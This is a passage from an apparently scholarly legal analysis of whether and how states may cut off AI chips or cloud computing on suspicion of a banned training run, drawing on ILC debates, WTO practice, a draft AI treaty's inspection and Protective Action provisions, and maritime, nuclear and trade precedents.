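An error is harder to deal with here. A duty to prevent banned runs would normally call for reasonable precautions, such as pausing a suspicious job while engineers check it. If the job turned out to be lawful, the supplier state would probably owe the suspected state nothing for a short pause. A year-long ban on every customer from that country would go well beyond the duty, and the supplier state would need some other justification if it had promised cloud access. The supplier state could also inspect the job far more easily than a foreign site, so it would have less excuse for taking a long time to check.

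### How the obligation decides who pays

The table covers cases where the supplier state cut off chips or cloud access because it suspected a banned training run that never happened. "Target" includes the suspected state's companies, which may also have claims under their own contracts.

| What the supplier state cut off | Obligation in force | Legal character of the cut-off | Who pays for the error |
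|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No promise to supply them | Retorsion | The target |
| Chips | GATT ban on export restrictions, and the security exception applies | Lawful under the GATT | The target |
| Chips | GATT ban, and the security exception does not apply | Breach of trade rules | Mostly the target, because WTO remedies generally look forward |
| Chips | Promise of chips in an AI treaty | Failed countermeasure, so a breach | The supplier state |
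| Cloud | No promise of access | Retorsion | The target |
| Cloud | Investment treaty protecting a customer's data centre in the supplier state | Possible breach of the company's own rights | Possibly the supplier state, which might have to pay even if it was right |
| Cloud | Promise of access in an AI treaty | Failed countermeasure, so a breach | The supplier state |
| Cloud on the supplier state's own soil | Treaty duty to prevent banned runs there | Performance of that duty, if the measure is a reasonable precaution | Usually the target |

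## The view that an outside body should find a breach first

The supplier state alone decides at the outset whether the suspected state has broken the treaty, whoever ends up paying for an error. Some governments and lawyers think a state should have to convince a court, an arbitral tribunal or some other impartial body that there was a breach before it suspends its own obligations. Until then, the supplier state would have to keep delivering whatever chips or computing it had promised. If it had promised nothing, the requirement would not affect it, because retorsion needs no breach.

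### The case against judging one's own cause

The International Law Commission debated this on 27 July 2000, and its *Summary record of the 2647th meeting* (2000) sets out the objections. James Kateka, a Tanzanian member, feared that the Commission would be legitimising "the rule of the jungle". Some developing countries keep money in the banks of rich countries, which can freeze it, while rich countries keep little in developing ones. A weak state might be able to answer a powerful one only with a note of protest. The United Nations report on that year's session adds that smaller countries also take countermeasures against each other, so the objection isn't only about differences in size.

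Maurice Kamto, from Cameroon, was more concerned with who decides whether a state is responsible. He argued that when a state takes countermeasures, nobody has yet established that the other state is responsible, and the state that feels injured acts as if it were an impartial third party. He wanted the text to say "State considered responsible" instead of "responsible State". Guillaume Pambou-Tchivounda, from Gabon, added that the state claiming to be the victim might turn out to be the one in breach.

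The ruling on Naulilaa came late and there was none on Mexican sugar, which supports the view that an outside body should find a breach first. Even where a court can order compensation, it does so after the damage, whereas a finding made before the countermeasure would prevent the loss.

Several governments told the Commission that countermeasures favour only the most powerful states. Many developing countries also support the General Assembly's yearly resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", which most Western governments oppose. The resolutions overlap only partly with this view, because they condemn measures contrary to international law and so don't clearly cover a countermeasure that meets all the conditions. Some supporters of the resolutions hold that only the UN Security Council may impose economic sanctions. That rule would be of little use against a training run in China,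 Russia or the United States, since each can veto the Council's decisions.

Scholars have found the idea attractive but doubted that it could work. Kateka quoted a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, which had called countermeasures "a dangerous opening of the legal order to power". The same group thought compulsory jurisdiction was hardly realistic, even if it applied only to countermeasures.

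### The arbitration scheme of 1996

The Commission came closest to requiring an outside finding when Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz was its special rapporteur, before Crawford. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Tams, 2002) recounts that he wanted to allow countermeasures only after a state had exhausted the settlement procedures available to it. He also proposed that once a state had taken countermeasures, either side could start conciliation, arbitration or court proceedings without the other's agreement. Even he made an exception for urgent measures of protection, according to a 1996 Commission document. Most members thought his plan too ambitious and settled on a compromise at the last minute.

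The International Law Commission's 1996 *Draft Articles on State Responsibility* offered a compromise. A state could take countermeasures without an outside finding, but the target could then take that state to arbitration "at any time", with or without its consent. The tribunal could do its own fact-finding and had to give a binding decision on the facts and the law within six months of the end of the pleadings. For disputes in general, the draft also provided for a conciliation commission, which could investigate on a party's territory unless exceptional reasons made this impractical. The commission had three months to report, and its recommendations were not binding.

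The target would not necessarily have got its goods back in the meantime. Tams describes the draft as requiring a state to suspend its countermeasures once the target started proceedings, but the text required this only if the breach had also stopped. A suspected state that went to arbitration while still training the AI system could have stayed cut off.

Crawford objected that the scheme was lopsided because it gave a right to arbitration to the state presumed to have broken the law but not to its victim. An injured state that wanted a ruling would have had to take countermeasures and hope that the other side began arbitration. Kateka proposed giving both sides the right. But the Articles apply to nearly every obligation a state can have, so this would have meant compulsory arbitration over almost the whole of international law. Igor Lukashuk, a Russian member, said that linking countermeasures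 to dispute settlement as Kamto wished would mean rebuilding whole branches of the law. In any case, an arbitration clause could bind only the parties to a convention, and the Commission was moving towards a text that would not be a convention.

The target lost a guaranteed tribunal only on paper, because the 1996 draft never became a treaty. It can still rely on any dispute clause that already binds both states. In 1971 India banned Pakistani aircraft from its airspace after a hijacking. When Pakistan complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, India argued that the council had no jurisdiction because the aviation treaties were no longer in operation between the two states. The ICJ rejected this argument in 1972. It said that one purpose of a dispute clause might be "to enable the validity of the suspension to be tested". Under the final Articles, too, a state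 taking countermeasures remains bound by such clauses. If an AI treaty gave a court jurisdiction, the supplier state could suspend its promise to supply chips, but the suspected state could still sue over the suspension.

Crawford thought it was enough that a state credibly accused of a breach could avoid countermeasures by stopping the conduct in question and taking the case to any available court. That is reasonable for a guilty government, but an innocent one has no training run to stop, and there may be no court available to hear the case.

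### The WTO as a working model

Governments can agree to stop judging breaches for themselves, as every WTO member has under the dispute settlement agreement in force since 1995. Article 23 requires a member seeking redress for a breach of WTO rules to use the WTO's procedure. The member may "not make a determination to the effect that a violation has occurred" on its own. The Commission's Commentary, reproduced in *Countermeasures*, cites the WTO as an example of a special rule, since a member needs authorisation to retaliate and gets it only for a proven breach.

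The complaining member first asks for consultations. If these fail, a panel of three (occasionally five) trade specialists hears the case, and either side may appeal to the Appellate Body. The membership adopts the resulting reports unless every member, including the winner, agrees not to. The loser gets time to change its law. If it doesn't, the winner may ask permission to suspend trade concessions of equivalent value, and arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount. The table compares the time limits with the timeline of the American complaint about Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef.

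| Step | Limit in the rules | The beef dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases | January to May 1996 |
| Panel | 9 months at most, with a target of 3 in urgent cases | May 1996 to August 1997 |
| Appeal | 90 days at most | September 1997 to January 1998 |
| Time to comply | Normally no more than 15 months | February 1998 to May 1999 |
| Authorisation, including arbitration over the amount | 60 days | July 1999 |

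The United States waited three and a half years for permission to retaliate, at a level of 116.8 million dollars a year. It waited fifteen years, from 2004 to 2019, in its complaint about European subsidies to Airbus. A complaining member gets no interim protection while it waits and normally no compensation for the years already lost, so another member can break the rules for years without penalty.

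A WTO member that retaliates before the WTO authorises it breaks the rules, even if its complaint is right. In 1999 the United States was convinced that Europe's revised rules on importing bananas still broke WTO law. On 3 March, while arbitrators were still considering the case, American customs began to demand extra security from importers of selected European goods. The arbitrators agreed with the United States about the import rules, and the WTO authorised retaliation on 19 April. The Appellate Body nevertheless held that the March measure was unlawful because the United States had not waited for authorisation. Under the ILC Articles, a well-founded accusation might have been enough to justify the measure.

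The system works as well as it does partly because of the kind of disputes it handles. Most trade barriers are published laws, so panels rarely have to establish whether they exist. The injury is usually lost sales, which a later settlement can stop from growing. A secret training run is harder to establish, and a later settlement may not be able to contain the harm it causes.

### Mexico's tax at the WTO

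The United States took Mexico's soft drinks tax to the WTO in March 2004, separately from the companies' claims in *Corn Products* and *Archer Daniels Midland*. Mexico asked the panel not to decide the case, arguing that the tax was part of a larger sugar dispute that belonged before the NAFTA panel that had never formed. The WTO panel refused, and the Appellate Body later confirmed that a panel with jurisdiction must exercise it.

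Mexico invoked a GATT exception for measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" rather than the customary law of countermeasures. It argued that NAFTA was such a law and that the tax was a means of making the United States obey it. The European Communities, a third party in the case, warned that this would allow countermeasures under the exception without any of the usual conditions. In October 2005 the panel rejected the defence. It read "to secure compliance" as meaning to enforce, which a government does at home. It also noted that Article 49 of the ILC Articles refers to countermeasures that "induce" compliance and does not mention enforcement.

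The Appellate Body reached the same result in March 2006. It held that the "laws or regulations" in the exception were those of the member invoking it, so they didn't include another country's treaty obligations. It added that, under Mexico's reading, a member could restrict trade because it had decided for itself that another member was breaking WTO rules, which Article 23 forbids. Panels would also have to rule on whether members had broken treaties unrelated to the WTO, which was not their job.

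The final ruling came two years after the American complaint, and Mexico kept the tax for another nine months. The slow procedure protected Mexico, which had acted unilaterally, just as it protects a state in breach.

### Trade countermeasures for breaches outside the WTO

The ruling left open whether a supplier state that cut off chip exports could plead a countermeasure to excuse its breach of the GATT, if the suspected state really had breached the cap. The GATT generally forbids members to restrict exports to one another, and the hypothetical AI treaty is not a WTO agreement.

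Danae Azaria, an international lawyer, argued in 2022 that a WTO member could still take trade countermeasures over breaches of other international law. A special rule replaces the customary one only if it covers the same subject and the parties meant it to. Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding covers breaches of WTO agreements. Its drafters ruled out self-help for those breaches and could have done the same for others, but did not. In Azaria's view, more than 160 states should not lose one of their main peaceful means of enforcing international law because a treaty is silent.

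On this argument, the security exception can't replace countermeasures, because it protects a member's own security in a war or emergency, whereas a countermeasure aims to bring the other state back into compliance. A state that seizes a foreign merchant ship in breach of the law of the sea may threaten nobody's security. Azaria also warned that if members can't plead countermeasures, they will stretch the security exception to cover the same measures. That would be worse for the target, since the exception contains no test of proportionality.

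The main objection is that the trading system depends on members not interrupting trade over unrelated disputes. Michael Hahn argued in 1991, before the WTO existed, that the GATT's security exception had replaced countermeasures. In 2002, Lorand Bartels found support for a similar view in the 1948 negotiations for a world trade organisation that was never created. Azaria replied that those negotiations came after the GATT and that the evidence consisted largely of one South African proposal, which nobody had accepted or opposed.

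State practice doesn't settle whether an outside body must find a breach before a state takes countermeasures. In 1974 West Germany closed its ports to Icelandic fish and argued in the GATT that this was a countermeasure against Iceland's conduct on the high seas. Iceland answered that the GATT dealt only with GATT matters, and no other government took a side. Governments have since tended to avoid the argument in trade disputes. When Saudi Arabia and its allies cut ties with Qatar in 2017, they told the ICJ that closing their airspace was a countermeasure against Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, but at the WTO Saudi Arabia relied on the security exception.

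Azaria has the stronger argument on the text, because nothing in Article 23 covers an AI treaty, and the Appellate Body never had to rule on a customary countermeasure. The harder question is what a panel would do with such a countermeasure. Azaria argues that the panel could decide, as a preliminary question, whether the other treaty had been broken, and pause if another tribunal was already considering that question. In the running example, trade specialists would have to decide whether a secret training run took place.

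The paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body has made both positions harder to hold. Members gave up retaliating on their own judgment in return for a procedure that nobody could block, but a losing government can now block it by appealing. In 2021 the European Union changed its law so that it could retaliate against a country that does this. The bargain still holds among members that have agreed to a substitute form of appeal, including the EU, China, Japan and Britain, but the United States has not joined them. It is difficult to tell members to forgo self-help for a system that may not give them a ruling.

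But Azaria had answered the fear of abuse by pointing out that WTO judges would review each countermeasure. A panel can still hear the defence, but if it rejects the defence, a supplier state outside the substitute arrangement can appeal and leave the ruling without legal effect. The suspected state could then win before the panel and still not get the chips. The Appellate Body stopped working because appointments needed every member's agreement and the United States withheld its own. A body set up to judge AI treaties could fail in the same way if it had the same appointment rule.

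### What a finding within days would require

Robert Rosenstock, the American member, gave the Commission's practical answer in 2000. He said that not every state accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction, that no other procedure covers every region, and that states will take countermeasures of some kind whatever the text says. Where no court has jurisdiction, a duty to obtain a finding first would ban countermeasures, and a government in breach could keep the ban in place by refusing to consent to jurisdiction.

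Where there is a court, the main problem is delay. A company with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of full speed, would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in about three days. Even a WTO panel on its urgent timetable would take months to report. Kamto recognised this problem and would have let a state act first if an impartial body reviewed the measure afterwards. He also pointed to emergency orders, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea was already issuing successfully, and regretted that the ICJ had no power to make such orders binding.

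The ICJ ruled in the LaGrand case in 2001 that its interim orders are binding. The case also shows how fast the Court can act. Germany applied on 2 March 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and the Court ordered a stay the next day, after only a meeting between its president and the parties. Arizona executed him anyway. The Court could act quickly because both states had accepted its jurisdiction and nobody disputed that the execution was about to happen. It ordered the stay without deciding whether the United States had broken the law.

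Courts can also move quickly by asking for less proof. In November 1997 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines asked the law of the sea tribunal to free the *Saiga*, a tanker that Guinea had detained. Within 21 days the tribunal ordered the ship's release on payment of security, after asking only whether the claim was sufficiently plausible. The tribunal's full judgment, which also went against Guinea, came in July 1999.

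A decision on a training run would also need facts. The closest precedent for getting them quickly is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any party demand a search of a suspicious site in another, though none has ever done so. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice and must allow access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours on site and must give preliminary findings within 72 hours of returning to base. Together, these steps could take eleven and a half days, plus travel.

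To rule within days, a body would need jurisdiction that every party had accepted in advance, members already appointed, and a right to enter data centres and read their logs. It would also need a way to hear secret intelligence without passing it to the accused government, and a rule about what to infer when a government refuses access. Its first ruling could only be provisional, on a standard closer to plausibility than to proof. Some of these rulings would be wrong, and the treaty would have to settle who would pay for the harm. The draft agreement from which the 10^24 FLOP figure comes provides for review within days, but general international law provides none of these arrangements.

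## The view that an AI treaty should set its own rule for acting on suspicion

States that want a faster procedure, or a different rule on who pays for a mistake, can write one into a treaty. Under Article 55 of the ILC Articles, the general rules do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules of international law govern the same question. The parties to an AI treaty could therefore set their own test for acting on suspicion and their own deadlines. They would know roughly what kind of dispute to expect, while the Commission had to write rules for every kind, from fishing to embassies.

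### What Article 55 allows

According to the Commentary, a treaty rule displaces a general rule only if the two conflict or the parties meant one to exclude the other; covering the same subject is not enough. The change can be small, as in the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets its court award "just satisfaction" where a state's own law allows only partial reparation, or much larger, as in the WTO's ban on unilateral findings of a breach. The general rules still govern whatever a treaty does not change.

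A treaty binds only its parties, so it can't take away the rights of third countries. It also can't override peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression. In 2006 a study group of the Commission, led by the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, added that the general rules apply again when a special system fails. If an AI treaty set up a council to rule on suspicions and the council never reached a decision, the parties could claim the right to take ordinary countermeasures again, subject to the own-risk rule.

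Scher and colleagues have drafted the fullest text so far. The draft agreement has fifteen articles, and Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as guesses. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as tracking chips and coordinating inspections. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would supervise it. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

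### Switching chips off when nobody can verify their use

Under the draft's Article VII, governments accept continuous on-site checks of every declared AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun the operator's declared work. If the technical body concludes that such methods can't give "sufficient assurance" that the chips aren't doing banned work, the hardware "must be powered off", and inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

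Under this rule, the supplier state doesn't have to prove that a banned run took place, which is the hardest part of its case. It only has to show that the available checks can't rule one out. A government that switches the chips off commits no breach. If it refuses, inspectors can see the breach, so the supplier state could easily prove it and respond with a countermeasure.

The cost falls on whoever owns or rents the chips, even if they have done nothing suspicious. In the earlier example of 10,000 accelerators idle for 30 days, that would be 21.6 million dollars in rent, even if every job on them was lawful. If engineers discovered a new way to disguise training as ordinary use, the technical body might have to shut down data centres in countries that nobody suspects, until it found a better test.

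Article VII works only at sites that inspectors know about, and in the running example the missing chips may be somewhere else. The draft's Article V partly solves this by requiring governments to declare every cluster above the same size. A hidden cluster above that size is a breach whatever its chips are doing, so the supplier state would have to find the chips but would not need to learn what they had computed.

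### Five days to explain

If the supplier state asks about the missing chips, Article XI requires the suspected state to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and "provide clarification within 5 days". The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, and Scher and colleagues shortened the period because digital work moves faster. Their text is unclear on whether the five days run from the question or from the acknowledgement. If they run from the acknowledgement, an answer could take six and a half days.

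Article 52 of the ILC Articles sets no deadline for answering a call to comply. The draft therefore sets one, which gives an innocent government a fixed time to explain itself. If the suspected government does not answer, the supplier state has a breach that is easy to prove.

A supplier state that isn't satisfied with the explanation can ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection. The suspected state must then let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and inspect vehicles leaving it. But the Council has no deadline for its own decisions, so a ruling within days would depend on Washington and Beijing agreeing quickly.

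Article XI does not oblige the supplier state to wait for any of this. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that governments will wait, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. Even five days may be too long, since a large cluster could finish a banned run in less time.

### Acting on "credible evidence"

Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" where there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is doing, or is about to do, banned work aimed at artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The supplier state wouldn't have to prove that a run was aimed at superintelligence, because another clause presumes this for any unauthorised run above the limits. Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

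The acting state must publish a statement giving the action's purpose, the activities and assets it targets, and the conditions for ending it. The state may delay the statement until "security permits". Other parties may not respond to a measured Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action for compliance with the Article.

Under this test, a government that acted on credible evidence would be within its rights even if the training run never happened. The test in effect excuses reasonable mistakes, so the target loses the right to take countermeasures in reply.

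| | General rules | Article VII: powering off | Article XII: Protective Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual breach | Checks can't rule out banned use | Credible evidence of banned work, under way or imminent |
| Notice | Call to comply, then notice and an offer to negotiate unless the case is urgent | None specified, but inspectors are already on site | Public statement, at the start or later |
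| What the acting side must show if challenged | That the breach happened | That it lacked sufficient assurance | That its evidence was credible and its action necessary and proportionate |
| Review | Only by a court with jurisdiction | Veto by either Council member | By the Executive Council, after the event |
| Who bears the loss from a careful mistake | The acting state | The chips' owner or customer | Probably the target |
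| Use of force | Never | Not involved | Allowed |

A chip cut-off seems to fall outside Article XII, which gives cyber operations, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes as examples of Protective Actions and mentions trade restrictions only among the things a government should normally try first. The Article's credible-evidence test and ban on reprisals would then not apply to a cut-off. If the supplier state had promised the chips in a trade agreement, it would still need a security exception or an ordinary countermeasure to justify withholding them. Read literally, the draft gives a government clearer permission to destroy a data centre on credible evidence than to stop supplying it. The list of Protective Actions is open-ended, so a supplier state could argue that it includes a cut-off, but the parties would do better to say so in the treaty.

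The draft offers a gentler option for new shipments. No party may transfer AI chips unless the technical body authorises it, although transfers between parties have a "presumption of approval". If the body withheld approval because a buyer couldn't account for earlier deliveries, the supplier state would have to stop shipping. Stopping would comply with the treaty, so the state wouldn't need to justify it as a countermeasure as far as that treaty was concerned.

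### Force, which a treaty can't freely authorise

Article 55 doesn't let states bypass the ban on force, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. The Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or with the Security Council's authority. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence would threaten every country so quickly that a government might have to act first. But most governments reject self-defence against a danger that is not yet an imminent attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments take such action, but they don't establish that it is legal.

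A state arguably consents to strikes on its own territory when it joins the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can give such general consent years in advance, and whether it can withdraw it once the aircraft are on their way. Countries outside the agreement, which Article XII also covers, have not consented by joining. They could lawfully retaliate against a strike, because the agreement's ban on reprisals doesn't bind them.

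### No duty to pay for a mistake

The draft does not require a state to compensate the victim of a mistaken Protective Action. It does discuss compensation for private owners whose chips a government takes over, for people who hand in chips voluntarily, and possibly for whistleblowers. If the Executive Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to other violations, by demanding more monitoring, making the offender give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending Protective Actions against the offender.

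The general rules would fill only part of this gap. A state that acted without credible evidence, or went too far, would have broken the treaty. The draft has no rule on reparation, so the ordinary duty to repair the damage would probably still apply. The offender could argue that the Council's list of responses was meant to be complete, but the text says only that responses "may include" the listed items. However, a state that acted carefully and turned out to be wrong would have broken no obligation, so an innocent target would bear the loss.

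### Supply as a condition of membership

Other proposals would avoid the question of countermeasures by making access to chips conditional from the start.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other members, and deny outsiders chips and possibly large amounts of cloud computing. Members that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut them off from advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe wanted procedures to check powerful members that are tempted to act alone, but didn't spell them out. If a member had promised another subsidised computing as one of the shared benefits, it would need a legal excuse to stop providing it before the expulsion.

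*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify that a country regulates AI properly. Participating states could refuse to export chips to uncertified countries, and the organisation could make such refusals a condition of their own certificates. A supplier state would then have to cut off an uncertified country. This would make states less tempted to leave enforcement to others, since a government would have to take deliberate steps to avoid enforcing the rules. But a country could lose its chip supply because its regulator was understaffed, even if nobody there had ever attempted a banned training run.

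Under the Secure Chips Agreement proposed by Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state unless an international agency had found it compliant with the agency's safeguards. Chips would be withheld by default, and a state that came into compliance could regain its supply. Belfield acknowledged that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this.

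Governments already run one scheme of this kind. Members of the Kimberley Process, set up in 2003 to keep rebel groups from selling diamonds to pay for wars, trade rough diamonds only with one another. They obtained a WTO waiver for the restrictions. In 2004 they removed the Republic of Congo because it couldn't account for the origin of the diamonds it was exporting, and nobody had to prove where the stones came from. They let it back in in 2007.

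Such schemes are better suited to slow pressure than to an emergency. Belfield argued that chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations soon overtake them, so losing access would hurt a country's AI companies within a few years or even months. But that wouldn't stop a training run on chips the country already had.

### How older treaties share the cost of error

The law of the sea comes closest to combining freedom to act on suspicion with a duty to pay. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas if it has "reasonable ground for suspecting" piracy, slave trading or a few other things. If the suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them, "it shall be compensated for any loss or damage". The warship's government must therefore pay for a reasonable mistake even though it has not broken the law. A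 2005 protocol on crimes at sea, which covers the transport of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, has a similar rule.

Navies regularly board ships on suspicion, but international tribunals seem never to have ordered payment under the compensation clause in Article 110. The nearest case concerned the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russia seized in 2013 after a protest at an oil platform. Russian prosecutors at first alleged piracy. A tribunal held the seizure unlawful and in 2017 ordered Russia to pay about 5.4 million euros under the general rules of responsibility. Russia eventually settled with Greenpeace for 2.7 million euros.

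The innocent side fared worse in a dispute between the United States and China, the two powers that would lead the draft's Executive Council. In July 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for about three weeks before Saudi inspectors searched it with American help and found no such chemicals. The United States said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence, and refused to apologise or pay. Article 110 would not have helped China, because no warship boarded the *Yinhe* and suspected chemical cargo isn't on the article's list of grounds for boarding.

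Trade law offers a second model, in which the government holds money until it makes a final finding. When a government suspects that foreign companies are selling goods below their normal value and harming local producers, it may open an investigation. At least 60 days later, after a preliminary finding, it can impose provisional duties, usually for no more than four months, or six in some cases. Under the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, if the final finding is negative, cash deposits "shall be refunded and any bonds released in an expeditious manner".

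Governments use this rule routinely. In 2018 the United States collected deposits on Canadian newsprint, then had to return them in full after its trade commission found that the imports weren't harming American producers. The refund didn't undo all the damage, because the *Tampa Bay Times* had already announced about 50 job cuts, which it blamed on the cost of the duties. A supplier state could similarly deposit the estimated cost of a cut-off with the technical body, and get it back if inspectors confirmed the banned run. The deposit would guarantee payment, which the law of the sea doesn't, but someone would have to estimate the losses within days.

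Nuclear supply rules put the risk on the buyer instead. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states unless it is "subject to the safeguards required by this Article". The standard safeguards agreement lets the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) act if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons. This provision is very close to the draft's Article VII. The IAEA's statute also lets the agency "suspend or terminate assistance and withdraw any materials and equipment" if a state fails to correct a violation in a reasonable time.

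The board has used these powers against North Korea. In April 1993 it found that it couldn't verify the country's declarations, and in June 1994 it suspended all the agency's assistance except medical aid. North Korea left the agency within days. Neither the treaty nor the statute provides compensation if the doubts later prove unfounded.

Suppliers that cut off nuclear fuel on their own have had a harder time. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred nuclear exports to countries without full safeguards, and India complained that stopping the fuel would break the agreement. The two governments settled the dispute in 1982 by having France supply the fuel instead. Their 2008 agreement lets a supplier that ends cooperation recall its material and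 equipment, but requires it to pay "fair market value". Neither side has used this provision.

The countries that benefit from a precaution do not share its cost in any of these models. The draft could add cost-sharing fairly easily, because Council members already fund its budget. At the rental prices used earlier, five mistaken 30-day cut-offs a year, each affecting 10,000 accelerators, would cost 108 million dollars. The United States and China could easily afford that.

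### Pretexts

Critics of a rule like Article XII would say that a "credible evidence" standard invites states to invent evidence. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, which it accused of making an ingredient of nerve gas for Osama bin Laden's network. Its main evidence was a soil sample. Chemists hired by the factory's owner found no trace of the substance, and the United States never made a convincing public case. The United States also opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation, and in 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the owner's claim for compensation. The Clinton administration may well have believed its evidence, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it did, and any standard that depends on secret intelligence has this problem.

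The draft's safeguards would have done little about this. President Clinton announced the strike and explained its purpose the same day, much as Article XII requires, but the required statement doesn't have to include evidence. The draft bars governments from using Protective Actions as a cover for regime change, seizing territory or taking resources, but it doesn't mention commercial advantage, the most likely hidden motive for cutting off a rival's computing.

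A duty to show the evidence to the technical body in confidence would help. So would a duty to pay compensation whenever a suspicion proves unfounded, as in the law of the sea. The acting government would owe the same amount whether it lied or made an honest mistake, so nobody would have to investigate its motives. The compensation would have to cover lost business as well as rent, since a government might be willing to spend 21.6 million dollars to delay a competitor's model by a month.

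### Two powers reviewing themselves

The Executive Council's review is weak because its decisions require consensus between its two members, the United States and China. Each could block any finding that its own action was unjustified, as well as any challenge inspection on its own territory. Other countries would have no vote when the Council judged them. If the two members disagreed about a third country, there would be no decision, and the action could continue because Article XII doesn't require advance approval.

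*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same text from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, has a broader council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries have seats, and most questions are decided by majority without vetoes. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law, but on this point their version is closer to ordinary ideas of fair procedure. Its political drawback is that Washington and Beijing would have to accept that others could outvote them. Scher and colleagues consider both countries indispensable and prefer a small council because it can respond faster.

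Neither version's voting rules require a state to abstain when the council judges that state's conduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule for challenge inspections. Its council has 12 hours to stop an abusive request by a three-quarters majority, and neither the state that made the request nor the one facing inspection may vote. If the council later finds that the request was an abuse, it considers whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost. Neither the rule nor the inspections have been tested. In a council of two, the rule would leave only one state to vote, or none if the dispute was between the United States and China.

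Under the draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits on training at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Applying the same rule to cut-offs might help, because a deadlock would then end a cut-off instead of prolonging it. Thirty days should be long enough for an inspection if the suspected state cooperates. But either power could end a cut-off against itself or an ally by refusing to approve it, even if the suspicion was correct.

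## Whether suspected training would be a breach, and how well it could be shown

Without a special rule in the AI treaty, a supplier state that has promised chips or cloud access can withhold them only in response to a breach that has already happened. The missing chips and the jump in electricity use in the running example fit a banned training run, but they also fit a run that hasn't started, a company acting without its government's knowledge, or work that the treaty allows.

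### Preparing for a run

Czechoslovakia spent eleven months building the works for its diversion of the Danube before it dammed the river in October 1992. The ICJ held that only the diversion, not the construction, broke the 1977 treaty. Until the diversion, Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached an agreement, so the works did not "predetermine the final decision". The International Law Commission adopted this distinction between preparing and committing a breach in its Commentary on Article 14. It added that where the line falls is a matter of judgement and degree, and depends on what the treaty forbids.

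If an AI treaty bans only the training run itself, then buying chips, storing them and building a data centre are all preparation. The owner could still sell the chips or put them to permitted use. A supplier state that stopped promised deliveries because of a stockpile would have no breach to respond to, even if it guessed correctly what the chips were for.

Some national legal systems let one party to a contract sue before performance is due if the other definitively refuses to perform. The Commission found no apparent equivalent in international law, although it noted that a state can break a treaty in advance by repudiating it. A government that announced it no longer felt bound by the cap might therefore be in breach before it trained anything, but preparing in secret while promising to comply would not count as repudiation.

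States can avoid the problem by banning preparatory steps as well as the final act. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop or stockpile the weapons or to make military preparations to use them, so a party can be in breach before any attack. An AI treaty could likewise forbid undeclared stockpiles of chips.

### A limit that takes days to reach

Training that has already started does not breach a cap of 10^24 FLOP until the total computing used passes that figure. Article 15 covers conduct that is unlawful only in aggregate, such as genocide or a systematic policy of discrimination. The breach occurs with the act that completes the pattern, but is then treated as having begun with the first act in the series. Lawyers could argue about whether a training run is a series of acts or one long act, but the cap is broken at the same point either way.

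In the earlier example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips took about three days to reach the limit, so on the second day the suspected state has not yet exceeded it. If the supplier state cuts off cloud access that day and the run stops for good, the breach that would have excused the cut-off never occurs.

A lower reporting threshold would mostly solve this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in eight proposals for AI agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring from 10^22, which the same 10,000 chips would pass in about 42 minutes. A secret run would almost certainly have broken the monitoring rules by the time anyone noticed it.

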